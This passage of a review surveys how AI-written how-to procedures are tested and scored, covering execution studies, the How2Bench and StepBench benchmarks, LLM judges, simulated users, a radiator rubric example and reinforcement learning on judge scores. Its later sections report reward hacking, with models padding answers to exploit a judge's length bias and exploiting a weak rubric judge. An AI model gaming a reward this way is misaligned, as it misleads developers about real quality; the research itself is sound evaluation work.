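Errors fell from 17% to 10% on the office printer and from 9.8% to 7.7% on the 3D printer, while times were about the same. With about eight people per version of each job, that is roughly four fewer errors on the office printer and one fewer on the 3D printer, which could easily be due to chance. People rated the moving parts most useful and the plain highlights least useful. This is similar to Heiser and colleagues' earlier finding that diagrams of an action work better than diagrams of its result.

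Adding visuals also gives the software more to get wrong. In a separate check of 100 steps, the text was correct in 96, but the full guidance, including the choice and placement of the visual, was correct in 65. Zhao and colleagues graded strictly, and some of the visuals they marked wrong would still have helped.

*Generative Tutorial* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used newer models that can generate whole scenes. Its system runs on a headset, captures the reader's table, and generates an image of how the table should look after the next step, followed by a video of the action. The 24 participants each did four tasks, two with this guidance and two with stills and clips from popular YouTube tutorials. Everyone doing a given task had the same written steps and narration. Two raters, who did not know which guidance a person had used, scored each step against a checklist.

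| Average quality score, out of 100 | Generated guidance | YouTube tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging a bouquet | 100 | 87 |
| Making red-bean mochi | 96 | 88 |
| Making a strawberry matcha latte | 92 | 81 |
| Setting a dinner table | 84 | 91 |
| All tasks | 93 | 87 |

The overall difference was statistically significant, but none of the differences on single tasks were. People took about as long with the generated guidance as with the tutorial. The generated pictures seem to have helped most when the result depended on the person's own materials. In the mochi task, 9 of 12 people rolled properly round balls with generated guidance, compared with 4 of 12 with the tutorial. A table setting follows the same convention in any dining room, so a picture of the reader's own table adds little and may show a fork in the wrong place. With generated guidance, 6 of 12 people placed the dessert spoon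 and fork correctly, compared with 10 of 12 with the tutorial.

People also moved on sooner after finishing a step, in 1.5 seconds rather than 2.5. Some said they had compared their table with the picture, which makes the picture a kind of check on whether the step was done correctly. But one of the clearest reductions came in table setting, where the generated guidance seemed to do worse, so a picture of the goal can make people more certain even when they are wrong.

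The improvement in quality is surprising given how many faults the pictures contained. Before the experiment, Wu and colleagues tested image and video models on 15 kinds of task and found at least one fault in 67 of 86 images and 82 of 90 videos. One image showed two LEGO pieces joined end to end when the instruction was to stack them. Models from August 2026 were faster than those from April but made no fewer mistakes.

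Some visual faults did no harm. One participant noticed that a cup had gained a second handle and carried on. Participants could fall back on the written steps, and the researchers had chosen tasks that the models could handle. Believable faults caused more trouble. When a rubber band appeared in the bouquet video, one person went back to check the earlier steps. Another could not shape the dough into a ball as large and perfect as the one in the picture.

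Fifteen of the 24 participants preferred the generated guidance overall, which is too close to an even split to mean much, and they split evenly on whether they trusted it more. The improvement in their work was clearer than their preference for the guidance. The participants were young and mostly familiar with AI tools, so older people who are new to these tools might find it harder to dismiss a faulty picture.

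### Where the instructions failed

The failures in these studies fall into three groups, although none of the studies counted how often each occurred.

| What went wrong | Examples |
|---|---|
| The content was wrong | Controls that did not exist (Padma Reddy and colleagues); the wrong materials (Hong and colleagues); pictures of the wrong result (Wu and colleagues) |
| The reader could not act on the content | Directions that depended on sight (Padma Reddy and colleagues); a hand gesture that people misread (Zhao and colleagues) |
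| The step was correct but the reader performed it badly | Touching the paper tray when the whole feeder had to be lifted (Zhao and colleagues) |

Experts can find errors in instructions by reading them. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) compared six models' answers to 991 Reddit questions against expert-written solutions. GPT-5.4 did best, but every model had serious weaknesses. On data recovery questions, the models often suggested risky actions before the user had secured the data, and even an otherwise reasonable action can ruin the recovery if it comes too early.

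Nearly all the evidence on first aid is of this kind. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, West, Edwards and colleagues (2025) graded two older models' written advice for five emergencies, but nobody carried out the advice. The review *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* found 15 publications from 2019 to 2025, and all but one were proofs of concept in artificial settings. Researchers have done little to test whether a frightened bystander can follow a chatbot's instructions for chest compressions.

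One way to prevent invented parts is to limit what the model can write about. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (D'Souza, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets part names, quantities and tightening forces from the product's design file. Ordinary software works out the order of assembly, and the language model only puts each step into words. A person must resolve every warning before the manual can go out. The researchers have shown the method on only one product, with six parts, and have not tested it on readers. It also needs the design file, which a chatbot rarely has.

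Whether someone can act on an instruction depends on the person. Most people can follow "Take the black panel", but a blind person can't, and an expert who checks only the facts would still approve it. The gesture in Guided Reality was also accurate: it showed a hooked finger for releasing a lever. But some people thought the hand was pointing, and one of them pressed and slid the lever for a while before realising that he had to hook it. A reviewer who already knew how the lever worked could easily have missed the ambiguity.

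Errors people make in carrying out correct steps are the hardest to predict from the text. These errors caused most of the failures that Balepur and colleagues examined in Planorama, even though people there only had to calculate and search. Real objects probably add to the problem. Frederiksen had earlier tested the same spoken repair guidance with wires on a screen, and people needed about eight fewer conversational turns on average than with the real wires and clips. Different people took part in the two versions, and the difference in turns could be due to chance. Participants found the guidance about equally helpful in both versions but trusted it less when handling real hardware.

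Better instructions can still prevent some of these errors. When shown only an arrow, some people using the office printer touched the paper tray, while those who saw the feeder move were more likely to lift it by the handle. In the preliminary study for RegulAR, Ye and colleagues found that people also changed steps on purpose, so not every departure from the instructions is an error.

An assistant with a camera could catch the remaining mistakes, but only if it flags them in time. In one test from *Omni-Life* (2026), a user asked an AI model to watch them assemble a toy vehicle and correct any mistakes. The model commented on the parts within the first second. About twenty seconds later, the user fitted the excavator arm backwards, and the model did not respond.

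## Scoring a procedure without carrying it out

Execution tests are slow, and a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot may want thousands of procedures scored overnight. Researchers have therefore tried to score the text alone, usually by comparing it with a procedure someone has already written for the same goal.

### Why counting shared words fails

The easiest way to compare two texts is to count the words and phrases they share. BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summaries, both work this way. A count like this can't distinguish an essential word from a trivial one.

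One of the goals in How2Everything is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. The procedure from the web goes roughly like this:

1. Write a notice to the co-owners with the conditions of sale.
2. Have a notary draw up a document with those conditions.
3. Send it to every co-owner and get a receipt from each.
4. Wait 30 days in case a co-owner wants to buy the share.
5. Sell the share to someone else.

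A copy of the original text that left out the waiting period would keep 53 of the original's 66 words, or 80%, but would deny the co-owners their chance to buy. Claude Opus 4.5's own version includes a waiting period but contains only about 59% of the original's words. Scoring by shared words would rank the copy far above Claude's version.

Perplexity is also easy to compute. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For each of five training runs, Chang and colleagues ranked nine stages of training by the model's perplexity on the web procedures and by how many acceptable procedures it could write. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 in one run but only 0.23 in another, where the share of acceptable procedures doubled from 18% to 36% between the last two stages while perplexity hardly changed. A model's ability to predict how one author worded a procedure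 is evidently different from its ability to write steps that work.

### How How2Everything works

Chang and colleagues started with 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials, spread over 14 topics such as food, health and transport. They used GPT-4.1 to extract a goal and an ordered list of steps from each page, and then narrowed the collection down:

- They dropped procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, and those that repeated themselves a lot.
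- GPT-4.1 removed procedures that depended on a particular product or organisation, used a software interface, consisted of pure calculation, called for open-ended creativity, had no fixed order or made no sense.
- GPT-4.1 rewrote the remaining goals and steps to leave one clear course of action, and listed the tools and materials.
- A final check removed any that still looked invalid.

This left about 351,000 procedures and cost $5,717. Chang and colleagues set aside 7,000 of them, 500 per topic, as a test called How2Bench. The rewriting made the goals very specific, which makes it easier to tell whether an answer is wrong. There are many ways to glaze nuts, but far fewer ways to give them a crisp candy glaze in a Crock Pot with a given list of ingredients.

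A model taking the test gets the goal, the list of tools and materials, and the number of steps to write. An LLM judge then compares the model's answer with the web procedure and lists any critical failures. The model's How2Score is the percentage of its answers with no critical failure.

For the apartment sale, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer went straight from notifying the co-owners to having the notary prepare the final sale. Every step sounds reasonable, but the judge flagged the missing 30-day wait. The answers from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 included a waiting period and passed, although neither answer specified its length.

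### How far to trust the judge

Chang and colleagues first had to find out whether people could agree on what counts as a critical failure. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In early pilots it was only 0.27. Many annotators either treated every difference from the web procedure as critical or missed indisputable failures because the answer read smoothly.

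The researchers improved the training, added examples and used a short test to select the three annotators who understood the task best. On 200 procedures, these three reached an agreement (alpha) of 0.59. Their agreement on where the first failure occurred was only 0.31, so the score depends only on whether an answer contains a failure.

GPT-5's verdicts matched those of the majority of the three annotators on 83% of the procedures. The annotators agreed with one another 85% to 88% of the time. To make scoring cheaper and repeatable, Chang and colleagues used 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts to train a small open model, How2Judge, whose verdicts matched the majority's on 80.5%.

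The annotators read the web version and the model's version of each procedure and predicted whether the model's would fail, but none of them carried out the procedures. The 80.5% therefore measures how well the judge reproduces trained readers' opinions. Chang and colleagues describe the score as a proxy that can't replace expert review or an execution test where safety matters.

The judge also depends heavily on the web procedure. Its instructions describe this procedure as guaranteed to work and tell the judge to rely as little as possible on outside knowledge. In one example from the instructions, a recipe for red lentil dhal, soaking the lentils for 30 minutes counts as a critical failure because the reference soaks them for eight hours. The reference steams its lentils in an oven, where a long soak may matter. The recipe being judged simmers them in water, which softens red lentils without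 any soaking. That recipe deserved to fail because the goal called for an oven, but the example also teaches the judge to reject a soaking time that would have worked.

The web procedures can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% of them as reasonable ways to reach the goal, but the same model had extracted and rewritten them, so this is a weak check.

The judge can also be inconsistent. One laboratory procedure for copying DNA gives exact machine temperatures and times. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only that the machine should run a program "optimized" for the purpose, and the judge failed the answer for vagueness. Claude Opus 4.5 also left out the temperatures and times, writing "appropriate cycling conditions", but it passed, even though the judge's instructions give "appropriate value" as an example of wording too vague to be useful. GPT-5 declined to give the steps, which counted as a failure,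 so caution also lowers a model's score.

Mistakes like these matter less when a developer compares models over 7,000 procedures than when they judge a single answer. When Chang and colleagues rescored the leading models with four different judges, the ranking stayed the same but the scores changed. One small model's answers passed 30% of the time with How2Judge, 27% with GPT-5 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score of 68% therefore doesn't mean that 68% of the procedures would work if someone followed them.

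### Scores and the number of steps

These are some of the results from early 2026, as scored by How2Judge. Developers have since released stronger models.

| Model | Answers with no critical failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 30% |

The models don't seem to succeed mainly by remembering the web pages. When Chang and colleagues showed models the same pages up to ten times late in training, scores on procedures from those pages rose by at most 3 points for a small model and 6 for a larger one.

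The best predictor of failure was the number of steps in the web procedure. Each additional step multiplied the odds of a clean answer by about 0.85 for GPT-5 and by 0.74 to 0.81 for the other models. Suppose GPT-5 has an 80% chance of a clean answer on a five-step procedure, or odds of 4 to 1. On a ten-step procedure, its odds would be 4 × 0.85^5, or about 1.8 to 1, which is about a 64% chance.

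The web procedure determines the number of steps, so the result mostly shows that longer tasks are harder. It doesn't mean that a chatbot should write fewer steps. A longer procedure has more actions to omit and more settings to get wrong. It also gives the judge more details to compare, so some of the additional failures may be harmless differences.

In early experiments, Chang and colleagues found that padding a procedure could raise its score even when they tried not to add information. They therefore required each step to be one concise sentence with a single main action. Even then, an answer that was longer by 10% of the reference's length had roughly 10 to 20% higher odds of passing. Some of that increase may be deserved, since useful details such as cooking times add words, but the padding experiments suggest that part of it is bias.

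### StepBench and the order of steps

A single verdict on a whole procedure doesn't show what was difficult for the model. Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to break the skill into parts in *STEPBENCH*. They collected 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and turned each into five short tasks. They also asked models to write the whole procedure from the goal alone, and scored the results with a judge modelled on How2Judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its reasoning mode, wrote the most valid procedures.

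| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 75.7% |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 73.6% |
| Find a step that comes from a different procedure | 66.5% |
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 63.0% |
| Write the next step | 79.7% |
| Write the whole procedure | 92.1% |

A model can write a valid procedure 92% of the time but put existing steps in order only 63% of the time, partly because the two tasks are scored differently. The judge accepts any order that works, whereas only the reference order counts as correct in the ordering task. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a different order can still be valid when some actions are interchangeable.

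In one example from How2Everything, a web procedure for stamping pictures in a Bible has the reader mount and ink the stamp before putting a protective mat under the page. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all put the mat down first. All three would have been wrong in StepBench's ordering task, but the judge found no critical failure in any of their answers, and having the mat in place before picking up an inked stamp may even be better.

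A few interchangeable steps can lower the score a lot. If two steps can go in either order, even a model with complete information about the task has to guess which order the author chose. If half of all procedures had one such pair and the model guessed at random, it would score 75% even if it made no real mistakes.

Longer procedures usually offer more such choices. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reference for 87% of two-step procedures but only 33% of those with nine or more steps. Its answers to the long ones were still fairly close to the reference, scoring 77 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 87 for the two-step ones.

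Some of the references may also have their steps in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 had removed steps it classed as unnecessary and rearranged others, and when three people checked 200 of the results, only 81.5% were judged correct by a majority.

Nobody has counted how many of the orders that StepBench marks wrong would work, so the 63% is best read as a lower limit on how often the model finds a workable order. A better test would record which steps depend on which others and accept every order consistent with those dependencies. For example, the water filter has to come out before the descaler goes in, but a jug for rinsing can be filled at almost any time before it's needed.

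GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.1% also calls for caution, because the StepBench judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of 200 procedures. It passed about a fifth of the procedures in which they saw a critical failure and failed 15% of those they considered sound. If it failed 15% of sound procedures for every model, even a perfect model would score only about 85%. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score suggests that the error rates vary between models, so a simple correction won't recover the true figure. The 92.1% also isn't comparable with GPT-5's 68% on How2Bench, because the wikiHow procedures are shorter, with a median of four steps, and the model could use any number of steps.

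Scores were also lower on newer material. On 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.7 points lower for whole procedures, after adjusting for topic and length. The average drop across all the models was about the same. Models may have seen the older articles in training, but the newer goals were also described in fewer words, which gave the models less information. Rahmani and colleagues don't think the comparison can show which explanation is right.

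The short tasks show differences between models that the overall score does not. Command A and Qwen3 14B wrote valid procedures at nearly the same rate, 67% and 66%, but Command A chose the correct missing step 59% of the time and Qwen3 14B only 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Across all the models, those that did well on any of the short tasks also tended to write more valid procedures. This may only mean that stronger models are better at everything, so it isn't evidence that practising one of the tasks would improve a model's procedures.

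GPT-5.6 Sol missed the misplaced step in a third of the procedures, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found it in 71%. A chatbot that checks its own procedure without a reference to compare it with may therefore overlook a step that doesn't belong there.

### What the scores leave out

Both tests can detect a missing action or a wrong setting, but not much of what helped people in experiments with manuals, largely because of how the researchers prepared the procedures.

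How2Everything told GPT-4.1 to record what to do, but not why, when it extracted steps. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the steps, it had to remove wording such as "if X, do Y" and either delete things to avoid or turn them into actions. Error-recovery notes usually take the form "if X, do Y", and many warnings tell the reader what to avoid. The references therefore contain very few explanations, warnings or recovery notes, and they give the judge no basis for detecting when an answer lacks them. A few remain, such as the last step of a procedure for checking a child's car seat as airline baggage, which tells the reader to file a claim if the seat is lost or damaged.

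How2Bench can even discourage state checks. The web recipe for glazed nuts has eight steps, so the model must also write exactly eight, each with one main action. If it uses a step to check that the sugar has blended in, it has one fewer for the cooking, and a recipe that would help a beginner more could score lower.

StepBench doesn't fix the number of steps, so a model can add a check without dropping another step. But Rahmani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 delete every step that wasn't strictly required for the task, which would rule out printing a test page after connecting a printer. The judge accepts harmless additions like this but gives no credit for them, so a procedure that helps readers catch mistakes scores the same as one without such checks.

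Step granularity hardly affects the scores either. How2Bench takes the number of steps from the web page. In StepBench, the judge would probably fail the two-step printer procedure for leaving out too much. But it could pass both the five-step and the 25-step versions, even though many readers would find one much easier to use.

How2Bench also leaves out software tasks, because menus change and a judge can't see what is on the screen. Researchers tested most of the manuals on software tasks. StepBench includes them, and its largest category is Android phones.

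Finally, each procedure gets one verdict for all readers. The model's recipe for glazed nuts failed even though an experienced cook could probably use it. The apartment procedure doesn't say which country's law it follows, so an answer can match the reference and still give a reader in another country the wrong waiting period.

### Simulated readers

Developers could try having an AI model stand in for the reader. Designers already have a suitable method, the cognitive walkthrough, in which they go through a task one screen at a time and ask four questions at each screen: Will users be trying to do the right thing? Will they notice the correct action? Will they connect it with their goal? Will they see that it worked? The purpose of a state check is to help users with the last of these.

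Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, compared AI models with people on six tasks in each of two phone apps, one for learning languages and one for booking trips. The tasks included finding a podcast and changing the currency. Five people tried each app while thinking aloud. GPT-4 went through each app five times and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times, using screenshots.

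| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Average trouble spots noted | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Together, the ten people identified ten trouble spots, while all 16 model runs identified only three. When two options looked equally good, people often said they were unsure and tried both, while the models picked the more likely one and moved on. People also misremembered where they had seen a feature, whereas the models had a full record of every screen so far.

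The prompt may have contributed to this. With simpler instructions, the models explored the apps almost at random, so Zhong and colleagues told them to consider every option before choosing. This let them finish the tasks, but probably also made them more methodical than a person using a new app.

In a second study, the models did better when the researchers asked them directly to rate how confusing each screen was as the models worked through the tasks. In all six runs, the ratings predicted where people had trouble. The odds that a person found a screen confusing were about two to seven and a half times higher if the model had flagged it. When the models saw single screens without the earlier ones, the ratings reliably predicted people's trouble in only two of the six runs.

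Even a fairly strong association like this can produce many false alarms. Suppose people have trouble with 10% of the screens that a model doesn't flag, and a flag multiplies the odds by 5.5. People would have trouble with about 38% of the flagged screens, so most flags would be wrong. The flags could still help a writer decide which steps to test first. But the study covered app screens, and nobody has shown that the same approach can identify which written steps cause trouble.

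A larger comparison gives less reason for optimism. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's simulated clicks with those of 3,431 people in 12 tests that companies and other organisations had run on their own designs. Each participant saw a picture of a page and clicked where they would go first to do a task. The simulated clicks followed a significantly different pattern from people's in 53% of the tasks. Describing the participants to the model in more detail didn't make its clicks much more realistic, and neither did using GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

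All three researchers work for the research arm of a company that runs a user-testing platform, so they have an interest in the result. With so many participants, a statistical test can also detect differences too small to matter to a designer. But the remaining 47% of tasks aren't all good matches, because a test can miss a real difference.

Simulated users are also more cooperative than real ones, which matters when testing whether a chatbot can help someone recover from an error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and many rated the AI agent more favourably than people did. A chatbot could do well with simulated users and still fail to help a person who writes only that the printer isn't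 showing up.

Telling a model to act like a beginner doesn't solve the problem. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models playing novices produced reasoning that was more coherent, wordier and more focused on the solution than what real learners said. The paper compares this to the way experts can no longer see what beginners find difficult.

A simulated reader is therefore better at finding faults than at showing there are none. If a capable model can't interpret a step, a beginner probably can't either. But a model that gets through the glazed nuts recipe without trouble may have supplied the missing cooking time from other recipes in its training data.

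## Turning the findings into evaluation criteria and training rewards

A judge needs specific questions about the text to catch a missing cooking time. The table turns six experimental findings into such questions. It pairs each question with something researchers could measure while people carry out the procedure, because a judge's answer only predicts that measurement.

| Principle | Question for the judge | Measure in an execution test | Evidence |
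|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal and starting conditions | Before the first action that depends on them, does the text name the result and everything that must already be true? | People who start in the wrong state, or have to start again | Moderate for the goal; weaker for conditions, where the support is mostly observation |
| Fit the steps to the reader | Could this reader do each step without facing a decision or subtask that the text leaves out? | Skipped steps, requests for detail, time per step | Moderate that the best size varies; weak for any rule on where to split |
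| Give values | Does the text give every time, amount and setting that the reader can't see or work out? | Wrong settings, pauses to look something up | Weak; no experiment isolates it |
| Include state checks | After a step that could go wrong, does the text name something the reader would notice if it had? | Steps between making an error and noticing it | Weak; no experiment isolates it |
| Put recovery text at likely errors | Does the text say how to recognise the error, what caused it and how to fix it? | Share of errors corrected, time lost per error | Moderate for beginners learning a program; weak for one-time tasks |
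| Leave out idle text | Does every sentence help the reader act, choose or check? | Time to the first correct action, total time | Fairly strong for long manuals; weak for short answers |

To answer the question about step size, a judge needs a short description of the reader along with the request. A model can satisfy every question but the last by adding text, and only the last rewards cutting text. This imbalance becomes a problem when developers use the scores for training.

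### One procedure, scored and rewritten

Suppose someone who has never done it asks a chatbot how to bleed a radiator, which means letting out trapped air. This invented answer imitates a common chatbot style:

Bleeding your radiators is a great way to improve your heating and lower your energy bills!

1. Gather a radiator key and a cloth.
2. Locate the bleed valve on the radiator.
3. Insert the key and turn it to release the trapped air, making sure the heating is off and the system has cooled first.
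4. Once all the air is out, close the valve.
5. Repeat for any other radiators that need it.
6. Check the boiler pressure and adjust it if necessary.

Regular bleeding will keep your home warm and cosy all winter.

A judge looking for critical failures might well pass this answer, since no major action is missing. But if each question in the table earns 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes, it gets about 2 points out of 12. One point is for mentioning that the heating must be off, though this comes only after the instruction to open the valve. Carroll's group found the same fault in its draft about removing disks. The other point is for step size, because most of the steps are manageable but the last one contains a whole subtask. The reader never learns which way to turn the key, what pressure is right, or how to tell that the air is out.

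A rewrite that follows the table might look like this:

These instructions are for a radiator filled with hot water from a boiler, not a steam or electric one. If the top is cold while the bottom is warm, air is probably trapped inside. Letting it out should make the whole radiator warm. You need a radiator key, a cloth and a bowl.

1. Turn the heating off and wait until the radiator feels cool, which can take an hour.
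2. Find the bleed valve, a small square peg at one of the top corners. Hold the bowl and cloth under it.
3. Fit the key on the peg and turn it slowly anticlockwise, by no more than half a turn, until you hear hissing. If neither air nor water comes out, the pressure may be too low. Close the valve, do step 5, then try again.
4. When the hissing stops and water runs steadily, turn the key clockwise until the water stops. If it keeps dripping, don't force the valve: leave the bowl in place and call a plumber.
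5. Read the pressure gauge on the boiler, if it has one. With the heating off, many home systems should show 1 to 1.5 bar. If yours is lower, top up the water as the boiler's manual describes.
6. Turn the heating back on. Within half an hour the top should be about as warm as the bottom. If it isn't, start again from step 1.

| Criterion | Before | After | Predicted effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
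| Goal and starting conditions | 1 | 2 | Fewer open the valve while the water is hot |
| Step size | 1 | 1 | Little change |
| Values | 0 | 2 | Fewer turn the key too far or the wrong way |
| State checks | 0 | 2 | More close the valve at the right moment |
| Recovery text | 0 | 2 | Fewer keep unscrewing a valve that doesn't hiss |
| No idle text | 0 | 2 | Unclear |
| Total | 2 | 11 | |

The rewrite still gets only one point for step size because it leaves topping up the water, a subtask that depends on the boiler, to the manual.

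The increase from 2 to 11 shows only that the rewrite follows the table. The effects in the last column are predictions, and some may be wrong. For example, most people who see water running out of a radiator will probably close the valve without being told. The rewrite is also about 230 words long instead of 90, which adds roughly half a minute of reading, and someone who skims may miss the part they need. It scores better on idle text, but readers now have to read 52 words before the first step instead of 16, so they may start later.

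### Testing whether the scores predict success

Researchers could test these predictions by giving each person one of the two versions at random and recording whether the top of the radiator gets warm, how long the job takes and what errors people make. Suppose that 70% of people would succeed with the first version and 80% with the second. The usual formula for the number of people per version is:

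n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need about 580 people in total. Detecting an increase from 60% to 80% would take about 80 people per version, but an increase from 75% to 80% would take almost 1,100 per version.

A trial of two complete versions would also share a weakness of the old manual experiments, which changed many features at once. Researchers could instead switch each of the six features on or off at random for every reader. About half of the 580 people would then see each feature, so the same trial could test all six with nearly the same power if the features don't depend much on one another. Checks and recovery notes probably do depend on one another, since a note helps only a reader who has noticed the error.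 Six tests at the 5% level would also have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false alarm if none of the features mattered.

Even a clear result would apply only to radiators. To validate the rubric, researchers need to test whether higher-scoring versions tend to work better across many tasks. They might take 60 tasks with two versions each and have ten people follow each version. Ten people per version are too few to show which version of one procedure is better, but the 1,200 attempts together can show whether higher scores go with more success. The analysis has to account for each person's skill and each task's difficulty, as Balepur and colleagues did, and researchers should choose tasks that nobody used while writing the rubric.

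The rubric should also predict success better than simpler measures do, such as word count or readers' preferences, because otherwise developers gain nothing from its six questions.

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human annotators, as Chang and colleagues did for How2Score. *APeB* (2026), a test of how well AI agents adapt to individual users, points out that such agreement doesn't show whether the scores reflect task success. It therefore compares its rubric scores with how often the right item was among an agent's top five choices, and finds that models that succeeded more often also scored higher. It keeps success as the main outcome and uses the rubric to diagnose failures. For how-to procedures, the main outcome should be whether readers succeed at the task.

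One validation won't cover every kind of task, either. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, the same AI judge's grades correlated with the human consensus at 0.58 for images but only 0.17 for work messages and 0.16 for acronyms. A rubric that predicts success for plumbing instructions may predict it poorly for tax forms.

### Training on How2Score

Developers can also use a score to train a model by reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of several answers to the same request.

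Chang and colleagues trained three small models this way, using procedures from a set of 100,000 and eight answers per request. They filtered out close matches between the training and test procedures. The second column shows scores from How2Judge, which also supplied the training reward. The next two columns show the gains as scored by judges that were not used in training.

| Model | How2Judge score, before and after | Gain, GPT-5 as judge | Gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Average change on 12 other benchmarks |
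|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3%, then 43.5% | 9.2 points | 9.2 points | +0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5%, then 48.6% | 8.8 points | 8.0 points | +0.06 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.3%, then 37.9% | 11.1 points | 6.8 points | +1.05 |

The gains of 10 to 13 points are therefore mostly real, in that they also appear when other judges do the scoring, though five of the six outside estimates are smaller. On the other benchmarks, which covered knowledge, chat, mathematics, code and logic, individual results ranged from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 5.4, with no sign of a general decline.

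Training the models to imitate the web procedures worked much worse than training them with the reward. It lowered scores by 1.2, 2.9 and 8.2 points in three models that already had chat training. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches a model to reproduce one author's version, while any procedure without a critical failure can earn the reward.

### What a length reward does to recovery text

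The training reward had three parts, each worth up to one point: the judge's verdict, a check that the answer had the requested number of steps, numbered correctly, and a reward for staying close to the length of the web procedure. In earlier runs without the length reward, the two Qwen models wrote answers 1.34 and 1.53 times as long as the web procedure. Their scores rose to 54% and 67%, so a small model came within about a point of GPT-5.

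Chang and colleagues interpret these large gains as length gaming, meaning that the models scored higher by exploiting the judge's known bias toward longer answers. That is plausible, but the references average only 97 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an answer 50% longer might also have room for the cooking times and lid settings that beginners need. Nobody tested the procedures by following them, so we can't tell how much of the gain reflects better instructions.

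The length reward gives full credit to any answer within 20% of the reference length. Outside that range, if r is the answer's length divided by the reference's, the credit is:

exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

The recovery note for a printer that doesn't appear in the computer's list takes about 40 tokens. Adding it to an answer the length of an average reference would make the answer 1.41 times as long and cut the length credit from 1 to about 0.27. Since the judge gives no credit for such notes, training would tend to remove them, even where they would save readers an hour.

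Adding the three parts also gives nearly the same score to a sound procedure that is too long and to one with a critical failure. A sound procedure twice as long as its reference earns 2.01 points: one for the verdict, one for the format and 0.01 for length. A procedure of the right length with a critical failure earns 2 points. The radiator rewrite is over two and a half times as long as the original, so it would get practically no length credit if the original were the reference.

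Developers do need some limit on length, as the runs without one showed. They could apply the length reward only to the main steps and allow a fixed number of extra tokens for a note on each error that people often make in trials. Each note would need a cap, because a model could otherwise move its padding into the notes. If execution tests are available, developers could penalise the time people take to complete the procedure instead of the number of words, since a note that takes ten seconds to read may save ten minutes.

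### Training on rubrics

Rubric-based training scores each answer against a list of criteria for the request instead of giving a single verdict. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Developers could use the six questions as criteria. Recent experiments, mostly on medical and scientific questions, suggest what problems this would cause.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with either a weak or a strong AI judge and had three more capable models check the results. With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after real improvement had stopped. By the end, the three checkers unanimously rejected 65% of the medical criteria that the judge had newly credited, up from 39% early in training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A judge can be good enough to compare models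 but too weak to train one, because training rewards a model for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

There were three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers, and each could occur in the radiator example. The judge might accept text that meets only part of a compound requirement, such as a recovery note that describes the error but not the fix. It might infer something unstated, such as reading "once all the air is out" as an instruction to listen for the hissing to stop. Or it might match only the topic and count "check the boiler pressure" as giving a value. Splitting compound questions into separate ones should help with the first kind.

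Some problems remained even with a better judge. In the medical experiment with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare answers from before and after training. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 2.9 lower for conciseness and 0.9 lower for factual correctness.

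Judging without a rubric also expresses a preference, so this disagreement alone doesn't prove that the answers got worse. The loss of accuracy is more worrying. The longer answers contained more incorrect claims, probably in part because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation. But the six questions for procedures have a similar imbalance, so the question about idle text needs much more than a sixth of the weight, and developers need a separate check that the values and causes are true.

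*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much a judge's credit depends on the required content. A model edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything relevant to that criterion but leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%.

A few undeserved points can reverse what the model learns. Suppose a group of eight answers averages 0.5, and one of them scores 0.6, including 0.2 points for a check it doesn't contain. Training makes that answer more likely because it scored above average. Without the undeserved points, it would score 0.4 against an average of 0.475, and training would make it less likely.

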